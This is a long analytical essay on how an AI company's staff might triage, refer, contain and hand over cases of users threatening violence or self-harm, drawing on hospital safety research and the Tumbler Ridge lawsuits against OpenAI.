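In England, patients and relatives can call as well under Martha's Rule, named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after doctors at a London hospital failed to act on her parents' worries. Hospitals give patients, relatives and staff a number to ring for a rapid review by a different team. They received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, and 72% came from families and carers, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). That is roughly one call a week for each hospital site that reported. Martha's mother, Merope Mills, told NHS England (2026) that the process is "not being overused", and the figures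 support that.

BMJ Group's *Martha's rule* breaks down the 10,119 calls made up to December 2025. About a third of them (3,457) helped staff recognise that a patient was getting worse. Treatment changed for 1,885 patients, 446 of whom moved to a higher level of care. Social Care Today's *Over 500 patients received urgent care under Martha's Rule* (2026) reports that the number of transfers had reached 524 two months later. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of these patients would have moved anyway.

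Hospital staff made 1,781 of the calls to Martha's Rule helplines up to February 2026, and 61% of those helped to identify deterioration, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). Staff calls were much more likely than average to do so. It is a little alarming that staff needed a helpline meant largely for families, because it suggests that the normal route had failed them.

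An AI company could open a similar line to relatives, former partners and its own employees, who may know things the logs don't show. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI ignored three warnings about a dangerous user, one of them from its own software. But a hospital team can walk to the bed and check, while an AI company can't verify a report as directly, and the caller may be an abusive ex-husband trying to get someone's account closed. A call from outside should therefore prompt a trained person to review the account quickly, but it should not automatically lead to a ban.

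### Training people to speak up

Hospitals also train staff to challenge their seniors, with mixed results. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule, under which a person whose first objection goes unanswered raises it again and then takes it further. In a second simulated operation, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly, but the study had no control group, so practice alone might explain some of the change. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a short workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated case. Those who took it before the case spoke up no more than those who took it afterwards. The second study is better designed, and its participants were experienced professionals, as the investigators at an AI company would be.

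Training in the criteria has also had limited success. Difonzo describes a simulation in which only 11% of nurses trained to use an early warning score calculated it correctly. More of the trained nurses assessed the patient immediately (77%, compared with 58% of untrained nurses), but chance could explain the difference.

None of these experiments measured whether real patients did better. A company should still teach reviewers how to object, since the training costs little, but it shouldn't depend on a tired junior employee winning an argument with an executive. A safer decision rule is that a recommendation stands unless someone takes responsibility for rejecting it.

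### Who decided at OpenAI in June 2025

*Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* divides failures to call the team into three kinds: staff fail to detect the deterioration, to record it or to act on it. OpenAI had detected and reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account eight months before the attack. The plaintiffs say that staff then raised the alarm and someone above them refused to act. Hospital research barely covers this kind of refusal, because a rapid response team is expected to come when called.

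The Wall Street Journal was the first to report an internal disagreement. According to The Next Web's summary, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold".

Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Bond reports that one complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone below him made the decision and that Sam Altman ratified it. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but does not know it at first hand.

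Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations concerns played a part. In the passages that Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision or whether the investigators recommended a referral.

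British Columbia's own lawsuit, filed on 21 September, gives a third version. It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The husband of the educational assistant killed at the school alleges in an amended complaint of 8 December that the company rejected the recommendation twice, partly because of concerns about its reputation and valuation. OpenAI had denied that motive in a motion of 6 December and said that Altman was not involved, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

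No court has ruled on any of these accounts. In November, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The hearing is set for 11 February 2027. On 3 December, the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The conversations from the first account should show what reviewers saw and how alarming it was, but only internal messages or testimony can show who overruled whom.

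The accounts may conflict less than the filings suggest. Under OpenAI's revised policy, a user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack before staff can refer the case. If the 2025 standard did require all three, an investigator could have been right that the user was dangerous even though a manager was right that the case fell short of the standard. Changing who decides would then not have helped much unless the company also changed the question from whether the case meets every condition to whether anyone has a good reason not to refer it.

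A written record would have settled most of this in an afternoon. It needs to include only the recommendation, the decision, the reason, the time and the names of the people involved.

### Four ways to decide

A company could let one accountable duty lead decide whether to refer a user to the police, require two people to agree, or put the case to a panel vote. It could also let one qualified reviewer's approval stand unless someone refuses it in writing. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

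| Rule | Delay | Bias | How it fails at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| One duty lead | Minutes if awake, 20 to 35 minutes if woken | Depends on the person; cautious leads under-report | The lead sleeps through the page, or closes the case half awake |
| Two people must agree | As long as the slower person takes | Strongly towards under-reporting | One person doesn't answer, and silence counts as "no" |
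| Panel vote | Often an hour or more at night | Moderate if everyone votes; under-reporting if someone is missing | Too few members answer, or the rest follow the most senior |
| One "yes" stands unless refused | Minutes, plus a fixed time for a refusal | Towards over-reporting | A single tired reviewer's mistake reaches the police |

An invented example shows how large these biases can be. Of 100 cases that reach the final decision, 10 involve dangerous users. Each reviewer says "yes" to 70% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, and reviewers err independently. Under the fourth rule, two reviewers read each case and a "yes" from either sends it to the lead, who refuses one in ten correct recommendations and half of the mistaken ones. In the cost column, a missed attack is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, the ratio from the earlier section on thresholds.

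| Rule | Dangerous users referred, of 10 | Harmless users referred, of 90 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One duty lead | 7.0 | 9.0 | 69 |
| Two people must agree | 4.9 | 0.9 | 103 |
| Majority of three | 7.8 | 2.5 | 46 |
| One "yes" stands unless refused | 8.2 | 8.6 | 45 |
| Refer everybody | 10 | 90 | 90 |

Requiring two people to agree is worse than calling the police about all 100 users. Armed forces use two-person rules for nuclear weapons because they most fear one person acting wrongly. With severe AI misuse, doing nothing is usually the worse error, and letting either person block a referral makes that error more likely.

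The panel does about as well as the fourth rule on paper, but only if all three members vote. If one is asleep, the other two must agree to make a majority, and the cost rises from 46 to 103. If each member answers a night page within 15 minutes nine times out of ten, all three will do so only 73% of the time. Real attendance can be much worse. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* describes a Nigerian teaching hospital that set up a four-person rapid-response team and called it 95 times in seven months. All four members never attended together, and nobody came to 11.6% of the calls. The absent clinicians said they were busy with other duties, as executives on a company's panel would also be.

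These figures overstate how well any rule that uses several readers works, because the readers' mistakes will overlap. The fourth rule also loses its advantage when only one reviewer is awake, because no second reader can catch what the first one missed.

Refusals do more harm than they prevent in this example. Without them, the total harm under the fourth rule would be 35 instead of 45, and they would be worth having only if a missed attack were less than about nine times as bad as an unnecessary police visit. But the calculation leaves out an important harm, alarm fatigue, because police who receive many empty referrals from a company will begin to ignore them. That is a good reason to keep the power to refuse, and to make it harder to use than the power to recommend.

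The fourth rule is probably the best default for urgent threats to other people, with one duty lead accountable for refusals. The lead has a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, to refuse in writing with a name and a reason. If the harm could happen before morning and nobody answers, the reviewer's recommendation stands. A newly woken lead should not refuse alone, but the reviewer can withdraw the recommendation. If the threat is weeks away, the case can wait until morning for a rested lead and a second reader.

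Suicide cases need a different default, because sending police to a suicidal person can itself be dangerous. Self-harm specialists should write that rule.

### Should lawyers have a veto?

There is a serious case for letting legal or privacy staff block a referral. A referral gives the police a user's private writing before the user has a chance to explain it. Investigators who read violent material all day may come to overestimate danger, and privacy staff may be the only people involved whose main job is to protect the user. Disclosure may also be unlawful in some countries.

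A veto gives the final word to people who bear few of the consequences of a wrong refusal. Company lawyers act for the company, whose interests can differ from those of both the user and the possible victim. For example, a company that argues in court that it has no duty to warn anybody may worry that frequent referrals will weaken its argument. A lawyer who is unsure about foreign law at night will naturally advise waiting, which amounts to refusing if the attack is planned for the morning.

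A vague legal objection may not hold up, as OpenAI found when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed. The company relied partly on British Columbia's privacy law and on the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley dismissed its "vague reference" to the provincial law and found that it had not shown that the federal act applied to ChatGPT. Her order doesn't establish that a referral in June 2025 would have been lawful, because she was deciding whether to unseal court records after the user's death. But a company can hold its own lawyers to a similar standard by requiring anyone who objects on legal grounds to identify the law and what it forbids.

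Lawyers can do most of their work before an emergency by writing down what staff may send to the police in each country where the company has many users. The duty lead can then follow those instructions at night. A lawyer on call can still improve a referral, for instance by cutting it down to the relevant messages, but should be able to stop one only by identifying a specific legal prohibition in writing. The duty lead, who has to answer for the result, should decide how much weight to give the user's privacy beyond what the law requires.

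If investigators and lawyers both report to one executive, as Kwon says they do at OpenAI, that executive can settle disagreements quickly, but an investigator who thinks the executive is wrong has no obvious way to appeal. Staff need another way to escalate, such as calling a named board member without needing permission, much as hospital staff can call Martha's Rule helplines. Public relations staff don't need a vote on referrals and can learn of a referral after it has been sent. Neither side in the Tumbler Ridge litigation has defended giving them a vote.

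## The first hour: sorting the case and containing the harm

Before anyone can recommend a referral, a reviewer has to judge how urgent the case is, usually within minutes and from incomplete information. Emergency nurses make this kind of judgement all day, and researchers have measured how often they get it wrong.

### How emergency departments sort patients

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, with 1 the most urgent. A nurse works through up to four questions in a fixed order:

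1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Would it be dangerous for the patient to wait? High-risk symptoms, new confusion, and severe pain or distress all count. If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many kinds of hospital resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient probably need? None means level 5, and one means level 4.
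4. If the patient needs two or more, are the pulse, breathing rate or oxygen saturation outside safe limits? If so, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise, the patient is level 3.

A patient who can't breathe gets level 1 before anyone measures a pulse, while levels 4 and 5 differ in workload rather than danger. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* reports that triage of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than 5.

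*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of the scale's accuracy. It covered 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020, and compared each nurse's rating with the care the patient later received. For example, a level 3 patient who later needed a life-saving intervention counted as under-triaged, and a level 2 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triaged. By these definitions, nurses misrated 32.2% of visits, 28.9% as too urgent and 3.3% as not urgent enough.

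The 3.3% looks reassuring only because few patients are critically ill. Nurses gave a level of 1 or 2 to just 65.9% of the patients who went on to need a critical intervention, so about a third of the sickest patients, including some with septic shock, were waiting among the less urgent ones. A misuse team could make the same mistake by reporting the share of all its ratings that were too low instead of the share of dangerous users it rated too low.

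Sax and colleagues judged the nurses in hindsight, so some of the "errors" involved patients who got worse after triage in ways nobody could have foreseen. Error rates also depend heavily on the definition used. The SINEH study, which counted patients by whether they went to a critical-care unit, found 65.5% over-triage with ESI. The Kaiser results do not cover version 5 of the scale, which came out in 2023.

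The pattern of errors is probably more useful to an AI company than the overall rate. Nurses placed 61% of patients in level 3, the middle of the scale. They were 18% more likely to under-triage Black patients than white ones, after adjustment for other differences, and slightly more likely to make errors in either direction outside office hours. Patients taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs had a 30% higher risk of under-triage, although their medication was already on record. A company should check whether its reviewers rate threats differently by dialect or language, and should show known facts, such as an earlier ban, on the reviewer's screen so reviewers don't have to look for them.

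Trauma care has targets for both kinds of error. The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for American trauma centres, has treated under-triage of up to about 5% and over-triage of 25% to 35% as acceptable. Hospitals usually calculate over-triage as the share of full trauma-team calls that prove unnecessary. The invented company in the section on thresholds would have an over-triage rate of 86% by that measure, because only 14% of the cases that passed its second review were dangerous. An AI company therefore can't use the surgeons' numbers, but it can still accept several unnecessary calls for each dangerous case it misses, as the surgeons do.

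### A proposed severity ladder

Companies outside medicine have adapted severity scales too. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels from a US military safety standard, ranging from "catastrophic" to "negligible", to sort faults in AI systems that process audit documents. Each level had a set human response, and fixed rules sent 97% of the findings to automated tracking and 2% to a person. But the documents were synthetic, and the monitors could not distinguish planted errors from clean data.

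The ladder below is a proposal, and there is no published evidence that any AI company uses one like it. The time limits start when a flag is raised, not when someone opens it, because otherwise a flag left unread all weekend could still appear to meet its limit.

| Level | Which cases | Time limit | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm is under way or minutes away | A reviewer acts within 5 minutes and pages an investigator at once | Google sets the same limit for its most urgent systems, and a much shorter one would need staff who do nothing but wait |
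| 2 | Serious harm could happen within a day | A reviewer starts within 15 minutes, and the team decides within an hour | A woken investigator may need 35 minutes to think clearly, which leaves 25 to decide |
| 3 | Serious harm is plausible, but nothing points to the next day | An investigator reads the full history within 8 hours, weekends included | The Florida woman went from a threat to saying she had a gun in a day |
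| 4 | Harm would take weeks, and only a specialist can judge the case | A specialist starts within two working days | A rested expert is worth more than a fast guess if software is already blocking dangerous answers |
| 5 | A user broke a rule, but nobody seems to be in danger | Within a week | Waiting endangers nobody, and the limit stops staff from forgetting the case |

The invented scorecard for threats assigns level 1 or 2 to a case with an automatic trigger or a score of 12 or more, level 3 to a score of 6 to 11, and level 5 to a lower score. The San Francisco threat against Anthropic's chief executive would have been a level 2 case, with a decision due on the Friday evening. Anthropic told the police more than three and a half days later.

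The 5-minute limit is realistic only when software detects the emergency. Otherwise, a flag has no level until a reviewer opens it, so a level 1 case can wait as long as any other flag in the queue.

Reviewers will probably overuse level 3, as nurses do, because choosing it feels cautious but doesn't wake anyone. The company should track the share of cases assigned to level 3 and tell reviewers to choose level 2 when they can't decide between levels 2 and 3.

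### The steps in order

The steps below suit a level 2 threat to other people. The suggested times assume one awake reviewer, and a second could do some of the steps in parallel.

1. **Confirm the flag (minutes 0 to 2).** The reviewer checks that the user wrote the words and did not paste in a news story or song lyrics. A user who pastes in a threat that somebody else sent may be the intended victim and need help.
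2. **Read the surrounding conversation (2 to 12).** The reviewer reads what came before and after the flagged message, then the user's other recent chats. The model's replies matter as well, because they reveal whether the user received any practical help. The reviewer notes the best innocent explanation and what would rule it out.
3. **Save the evidence (12 to 14).** This has to come before any step the user could notice, since users can delete their chats. The copy should include both sides of the conversation, exact times with the time zone, and payment and login records. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI had handed over only his client's half.
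4. **Look for linked accounts (14 to 20).** Accounts may share a phone number, payment card, device or network address.
5. **Estimate place and identity (20 to 25).** A network address usually gives a rough location, but software that hides it can make it wrong by a continent. Two independent clues should agree before anyone relies on them. The account holder may also not be the person typing, for example if a family shares one account.
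6. **Choose containment (25 to 30).**
7. **Call the specialist (30 to 40).** For a threat this is someone trained in threat assessment. Anyone who needs to be woken should get the page at the start.
8. **Decide, or set the next decision time (40 to 60).** If the team can't decide yet, it writes down what it is waiting for, who will look again and when. A status such as "monitoring" with no time attached lets a case drift for days.

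At level 1 the order changes. The reviewer confirms the flag, estimates the place and calls for help, and does the rest while waiting.

### Whether a written list helps

In a 2013 trial, 17 operating-room teams from three American hospitals handled 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrests and massive bleeding. Each team used a checklist for half of its crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory for the rest. Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps from memory and 6% with a checklist, and every team did better with the checklists.

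Later simulations mostly support this. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* (Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 teams, which missed 29.8% of critical steps with no checklist, 18.3% with a paper one and 15.1% with one displayed in a headset. The headset's small advantage over paper could easily be chance, and heart-rate measurements suggested that it made anaesthetists work harder mentally. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a surgical-ward simulation in which a written aid cut missed steps from 33% to 10%. It also notes that stress impairs attention and recall, so a list should help most in an emergency.

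However, a randomised trial in primary-care clinics found no significant benefit from checklists. The trial, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, tested staff at their own workplaces and notes that the earlier trials used volunteers in simulation centres. The clinic staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly 76% of the time, and a checklist can't teach that skill. None of these trials measured whether real patients did better.

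A checklist should help an on-call reviewer with the steps that people forget under stress, such as saving the model's replies or searching for a second account. It will not help the reviewer judge whether a user means what they write. Intuition is also less reliable here than in a hospital. Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that people can trust their intuition only in settings with regular patterns, and only after good feedback on earlier judgements. Misuse reviewers seldom get that feedback, so they should not close a case just because it feels harmless.

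Checklists are also cheap. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, though not among their ten most important priorities. The experts were considering attacks on AI systems rather than threats by users, but a misuse checklist would cost no more to write.

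### Self-harm, weapons and cyberattacks

In a self-harm case, software should show helplines and supportive text immediately, before anyone reviews the conversation. The reviewer calls the mental health specialist first and estimates the user's location early, in case an ambulance has to be sent. Containment comes last, if it is needed at all, but a reviewer who finds that the model has been encouraging the user should stop that at once, such as by moving the conversation to a safer model rather than closing the account.

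California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, will set some of the steps for cases involving children from July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child using its companion chatbot, it must do at least one of the following: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that could put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company must also keep, for at least three years, the child's account and any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, so deleting the account as part of a ban would break the law.

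When a user asks for help with weapons, the reviewer should first find out what the model has already told them. A refused request for a dangerous method is still a warning, but if the model answered, the user has the information and others may be able to get it through the same gap in the safeguards. The reviewer should confirm that the software now blocks such answers and save the evidence somewhere with restricted access, because copying weapon instructions into an ordinary case file spreads them further. Working out where the user lives can usually wait for the specialist.

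In a cyberattack, the company should cut off access within minutes, before the reviewer has finished reading, because the attacker may be using the model to carry out the attack. It should cut off linked accounts at the same time, or the attacker will move to another one. Staff need to preserve the logs as they cut access, since these may be the only record of which organisations the attacker has entered. They should then call those organisations and the owner of any stolen access key. A mistaken cut-off can stop a legitimate security tester's work for an hour, a fairly small harm compared with a data theft.

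### Ban, pause, warn or watch

| Choice | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | All further use of the account | The company loses sight of the user |
| Pause | The same, but staff can reverse it | The user knows that someone has noticed |
| End the chat | One line of conversation | The user can start another |
| Warn | Some impulsive users | Determined users learn to be careful |
| Limit the answers | Help with weapons, targets or methods | The user may notice the refusals |
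| Leave open and watch | Nothing directly | Someone has to keep watching |

When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. This works for most violations, such as fraud or spam, where the company only needs to stop the misuse. When someone's life is at risk, the conversations may be the only evidence of what the user will do next, and a ban ends those conversations.

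The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a ban may achieve little. O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it did not find the shooter's second account until her name was public. She did not say in her letter when the shooter opened it. If the account existed in June 2025, a search for linked accounts could have found it then. If the shooter opened it after the ban, OpenAI lost sight of her conversations while she kept using ChatGPT. Either way, closing the first account was no reason to treat the case as finished.

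Leaving the account open has serious problems too. The company would knowingly continue to serve someone who may be planning a killing, and the model might say something that helps or encourages that person. Reviewers would also read more of a user's private conversations because of a suspicion that will usually prove wrong. If nobody is assigned to read the conversations, leaving the account open is worse than a ban, because the danger remains and nobody uses the information.

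Limiting the answers avoids some of these problems, and OpenAI has begun to do this for all users. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks or explain which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. Teenagers will not get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when the question looks harmless. A company could apply much stricter limits to a single account under review, so that the user can still talk to the model but gets nothing useful for an attack.

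When a user threatens other people, the best default is to pause the account after staff have saved the evidence and searched for other accounts linked to it. A pause is reversible and gives staff time to decide. Strict limits with live monitoring are better when the user is online, the messages reveal where the user is or what they are about to do, and a reviewer is free to read them as they arrive. A ban should wait until the team has decided whether to tell anyone outside the company, and the team should set a date to search again for new accounts. A ban also works better when someone else can keep an eye on the person. For example, since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

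Nobody has published a test of how a ban, a pause or a warning affects what a dangerous user does next, so this ranking is based on reasoning. Companies could compare some of the milder options fairly easily, for example by measuring how often users return to violent topics after a warning or after an ended chat.

### California's proposed pause

In 2026 California legislators considered requiring a pause by law. Assembly Bill 1988, by Gail Pellerin, would have covered companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) notes that general chatbots such as ChatGPT can also meet the definition. The bill would have applied to any "credible crisis expression", a statement that in context reasonably indicates a wish or intent to harm oneself or others.

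After the first such statement, the chatbot would have had to warn the user, encourage them to seek human support and show contact details for 988, the American suicide and crisis line. After a second statement within 72 hours, it would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the statement in context, chosen a course of action and recorded the reason. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment or give the user an assessment of their risk.

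The first version of the bill, shown in the marked-up text of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), set a fixed 20-minute pause with no human review. The amendment of 14 April made the pause unlimited but set no deadline for the moderator, so a suicidal person could have lost the chatbot at 3 a.m. and waited until Monday for someone to read the case. A better rule would require a trained person to review the case within 20 minutes and, if nobody does, restore the chatbot in a restricted form.

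The bill's findings cite research on crisis counselling for the claim that pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. But a counsellor stays with the caller, while the bill would have left the user alone with a message and a phone number. The bill also treated suicidal and violent statements alike, so its message would have warned someone planning an attack that the software had noticed them.

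The review workload looks manageable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 16 million Californians use it each week, that is 24,000 people. If one in ten makes a second statement within 72 hours and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 1,200 hours a week, or about 30 full-time staff. The user count, repeat rate and review time are guesses, and violent statements would add to the total.

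The bill died in the state Senate's privacy committee, according to *Legislative Update* (Helms, 2026), a memo dated 23 July from the state board that licenses therapists. It had reached the Senate on 21 May, and three committee hearings in June were cancelled at its author's request (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026). The board had supported the bill and recommended that it require training for the moderators. The only opponent listed in the Assembly analysis is a broadband and video trade association, which wanted a narrower definition of a companion chatbot.

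### An invented case, minute by minute

At 11 p.m. on a Saturday, a man tells a chatbot that he will shoot his former swimming coach when the doors open for a competition the next morning. He names the coach and says he has his uncle's shotgun.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The threat meets an automatic trigger. The software pages the on-call investigator and puts the case at the top of the queue. |
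| 2 | The reviewer on duty confirms that the man typed the words himself and is still online. The danger is hours away, so she rates the case level 2. |
| 4 | The investigator answers from home and gets out of bed. She makes no decisions yet. |
| 12 | The reviewer has read a month of chats. Three weeks ago the man wanted help appealing against his dismissal from the club. Tonight he asked when the doors open. He may be an angry man showing off, but nothing he has written rules out a real plan. |
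| 14 | She saves both sides of the conversations and the account records. |
| 18 | She finds a second account with the same phone number. That afternoon he used it to ask about parking at the pool. |
| 23 | His billing address and phone number point to the same town, and the pool's public calendar lists a competition at 9 a.m. |
| 25 | He is still writing, and says he is drinking in his kitchen. She leaves both accounts open, sets the model to refuse anything about the coach, the pool or weapons, and keeps reading. |
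| 28 | She recommends telling the police. The duty lead has until minute 58 to refuse in writing. |
| 30 | A threat-assessment specialist joins by phone. He is most concerned about the deadline and the question about parking, which suggests preparation. |
| 38 | The investigator has now been awake for over half an hour. She reads the messages herself and agrees with the recommendation. |
| 45 | The duty lead records that he will not refuse, and the investigator rings the police. |
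| 52 | The man logs off. The reviewer pauses both accounts at once. |
| 58 | The team sets its next decision for 12.30 a.m., when it will check with the police and search again for new accounts. |

The decision not to pause his accounts at minute 25 is the most debatable. A pause would have been simpler, but it would have alerted him to the review while he was at home, drunk and possibly armed, before the police knew anything. If the reviewer had been handling other urgent cases, she should have paused the accounts, because nobody would have been reading his messages.

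If the public calendar checked at minute 23 had listed no competition, the threat would have looked more like a fantasy. The reviewer should still have kept the case at level 2, because the user might have got the date wrong or meant a different pool, and his claim to have a shotgun would still be unexplained.

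## Handing a case to the next person

The invented shooting threat is still open at 11.58 p.m., and the team plans to make its next decision in half an hour. If the reviewer's shift ends at midnight, her replacement will help make that decision without having read the man's chats. Information can get lost in the handoff, and it can become unclear who is responsible for the case.

### What goes missing

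Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, measured how much information was lost in simulated hand-offs at Geneva's university hospitals. Thirty doctors each took over four patients on a Friday evening, answered nurses' calls that added two more patients, and then handed all six to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed on the essential content of each case. On average, the participants passed on 52% of that content, and 63% of what they said was not on the list. Supervisors did no better than residents, although they had 6.5 more years of experience on average.

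Some of this gap reflects disagreement about what is essential, since another panel might have written a different list. More worryingly, 54% of the handoffs contained no plan for what might go wrong, though the panel thought three of the eight possible cases did not need one.

Handoffs can also leave it unclear who is responsible. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, read 74 safety reports from the orthopaedic departments of two American trauma centres. Confusion about who was responsible for a patient during a handoff was the most common communication problem (22%), ahead of inadequate information (17%). In their survey of staff, 73% said important information was sometimes or often lost at shift changes.

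An AI company has one advantage over a hospital in handing over a case, because the next reviewer can read exactly what the user wrote. But reading takes time, and the log does not show what the previous reviewer suspected, which explanations she ruled out, or whom she promised to call back.

### SBAR for asking, I-PASS for handing over

Hospitals mostly use two handoff formats. One is SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It came from the US Navy's submarine service, and Kaiser Permanente adapted it for medicine. It suits a short call in which one person wants another to do something, such as the reviewer's call to the investigator four minutes into the invented case.

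| Element | Question | What the reviewer could say at 11.04 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What is happening? | A user has threatened to shoot a named man tomorrow morning. He is online now. |
| Background | What led to it? | The target is his former swimming coach. I haven't read his earlier chats yet. |
| Assessment | What do I think it is? | Level 2. He says he has his uncle's shotgun, and I can't tell whether that's true. |
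| Recommendation | What do I want from you? | Please get up now and be ready to decide about the police by midnight. |

The recommendation matters most for junior staff, because the format requires them to ask for something specific. In *SBAR improves nurse–physician communication and reduces unexpected death* (2013), De Meester and colleagues trained nurses on 16 wards of a Belgian hospital to use SBAR. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while unplanned admissions to intensive care rose, possibly because nurses got help sooner. However, the study had no comparison group, and deaths this rare can fall by chance. Müller and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of SBAR in 2018 and found moderate evidence that it makes patients safer.

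I-PASS is longer, and its developers designed it for transferring responsibility. Its five elements translate easily to a misuse case:

- **Illness severity.** The speaker starts with how urgent the case is, so the listener knows how closely to attend to the rest.
- **Patient summary.** This covers what happened, what staff have done and what they think is going on. At an AI company it would be a summary of the user and the threat.
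- **Action list.** Each remaining task has an owner and a time.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning.** The speaker says what might happen next and what to do about it, in the form "if this, then that".
- **Synthesis by receiver.** The person taking over summarises the case aloud, and the speaker corrects any mistakes.

Doctors rarely follow this order unprompted. In Geneva, 97% of handoffs began with the patient summary, and about half ended with the severity. A tired listener may therefore hear a case's whole history before learning that it is urgent.

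### Repeating the case back

The last step, summarising the case back, is the easiest to skip because both people usually believe they have understood each other. All 30 doctors in Geneva asked questions when they took over their patients, but only one summarised a case back, and only for a single patient. A summary can expose misunderstandings that the listener hasn't noticed and so wouldn't ask about. Huber and colleagues cite research in which the most important point about a patient was not communicated in 60% of handoffs, although the speaker was convinced that it had been.

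*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger and colleagues, 2004) tested read-back on laboratory results. Staff asked the person on the phone to repeat each result, which caught 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%. Read-back is also an easy way to check the many names and numbers in a misuse case, such as the place, the date and the target's name. It is less certain that it corrects a misjudgement, such as taking a serious threat for a joke.

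Repeating back the details is most useful when an investigator has just woken up, because she may feel alert but miss half of what she is told. If she can't repeat the target, the deadline and her next task, the reviewer should call the backup as well.

Having the receiver summarize each case takes time. Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*, asked emergency staff in Oregon how they would change I-PASS. Most wanted the receiver to give one brief summary after hearing about all the patients, instead of one after each. A misuse team could do the same for routine cases and have the receiver summarize each level 1 or 2 case separately.

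### The nine-hospital study and what followed

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) evaluates I-PASS, a handoff programme introduced for trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. It compares the six months before the programme with the six months after, covering 10,740 admissions. Trained nurses searched the patients' records for errors, so the results did not depend on doctors reporting their own.

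| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that staff could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, or about one fewer preventable injury for every 71 admissions. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement took no extra time at the end of a doctor's shift.

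The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes in care could explain part of the fall. Harm that better communication could not prevent (third row) barely changed, as one would expect if I-PASS caused the improvement. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

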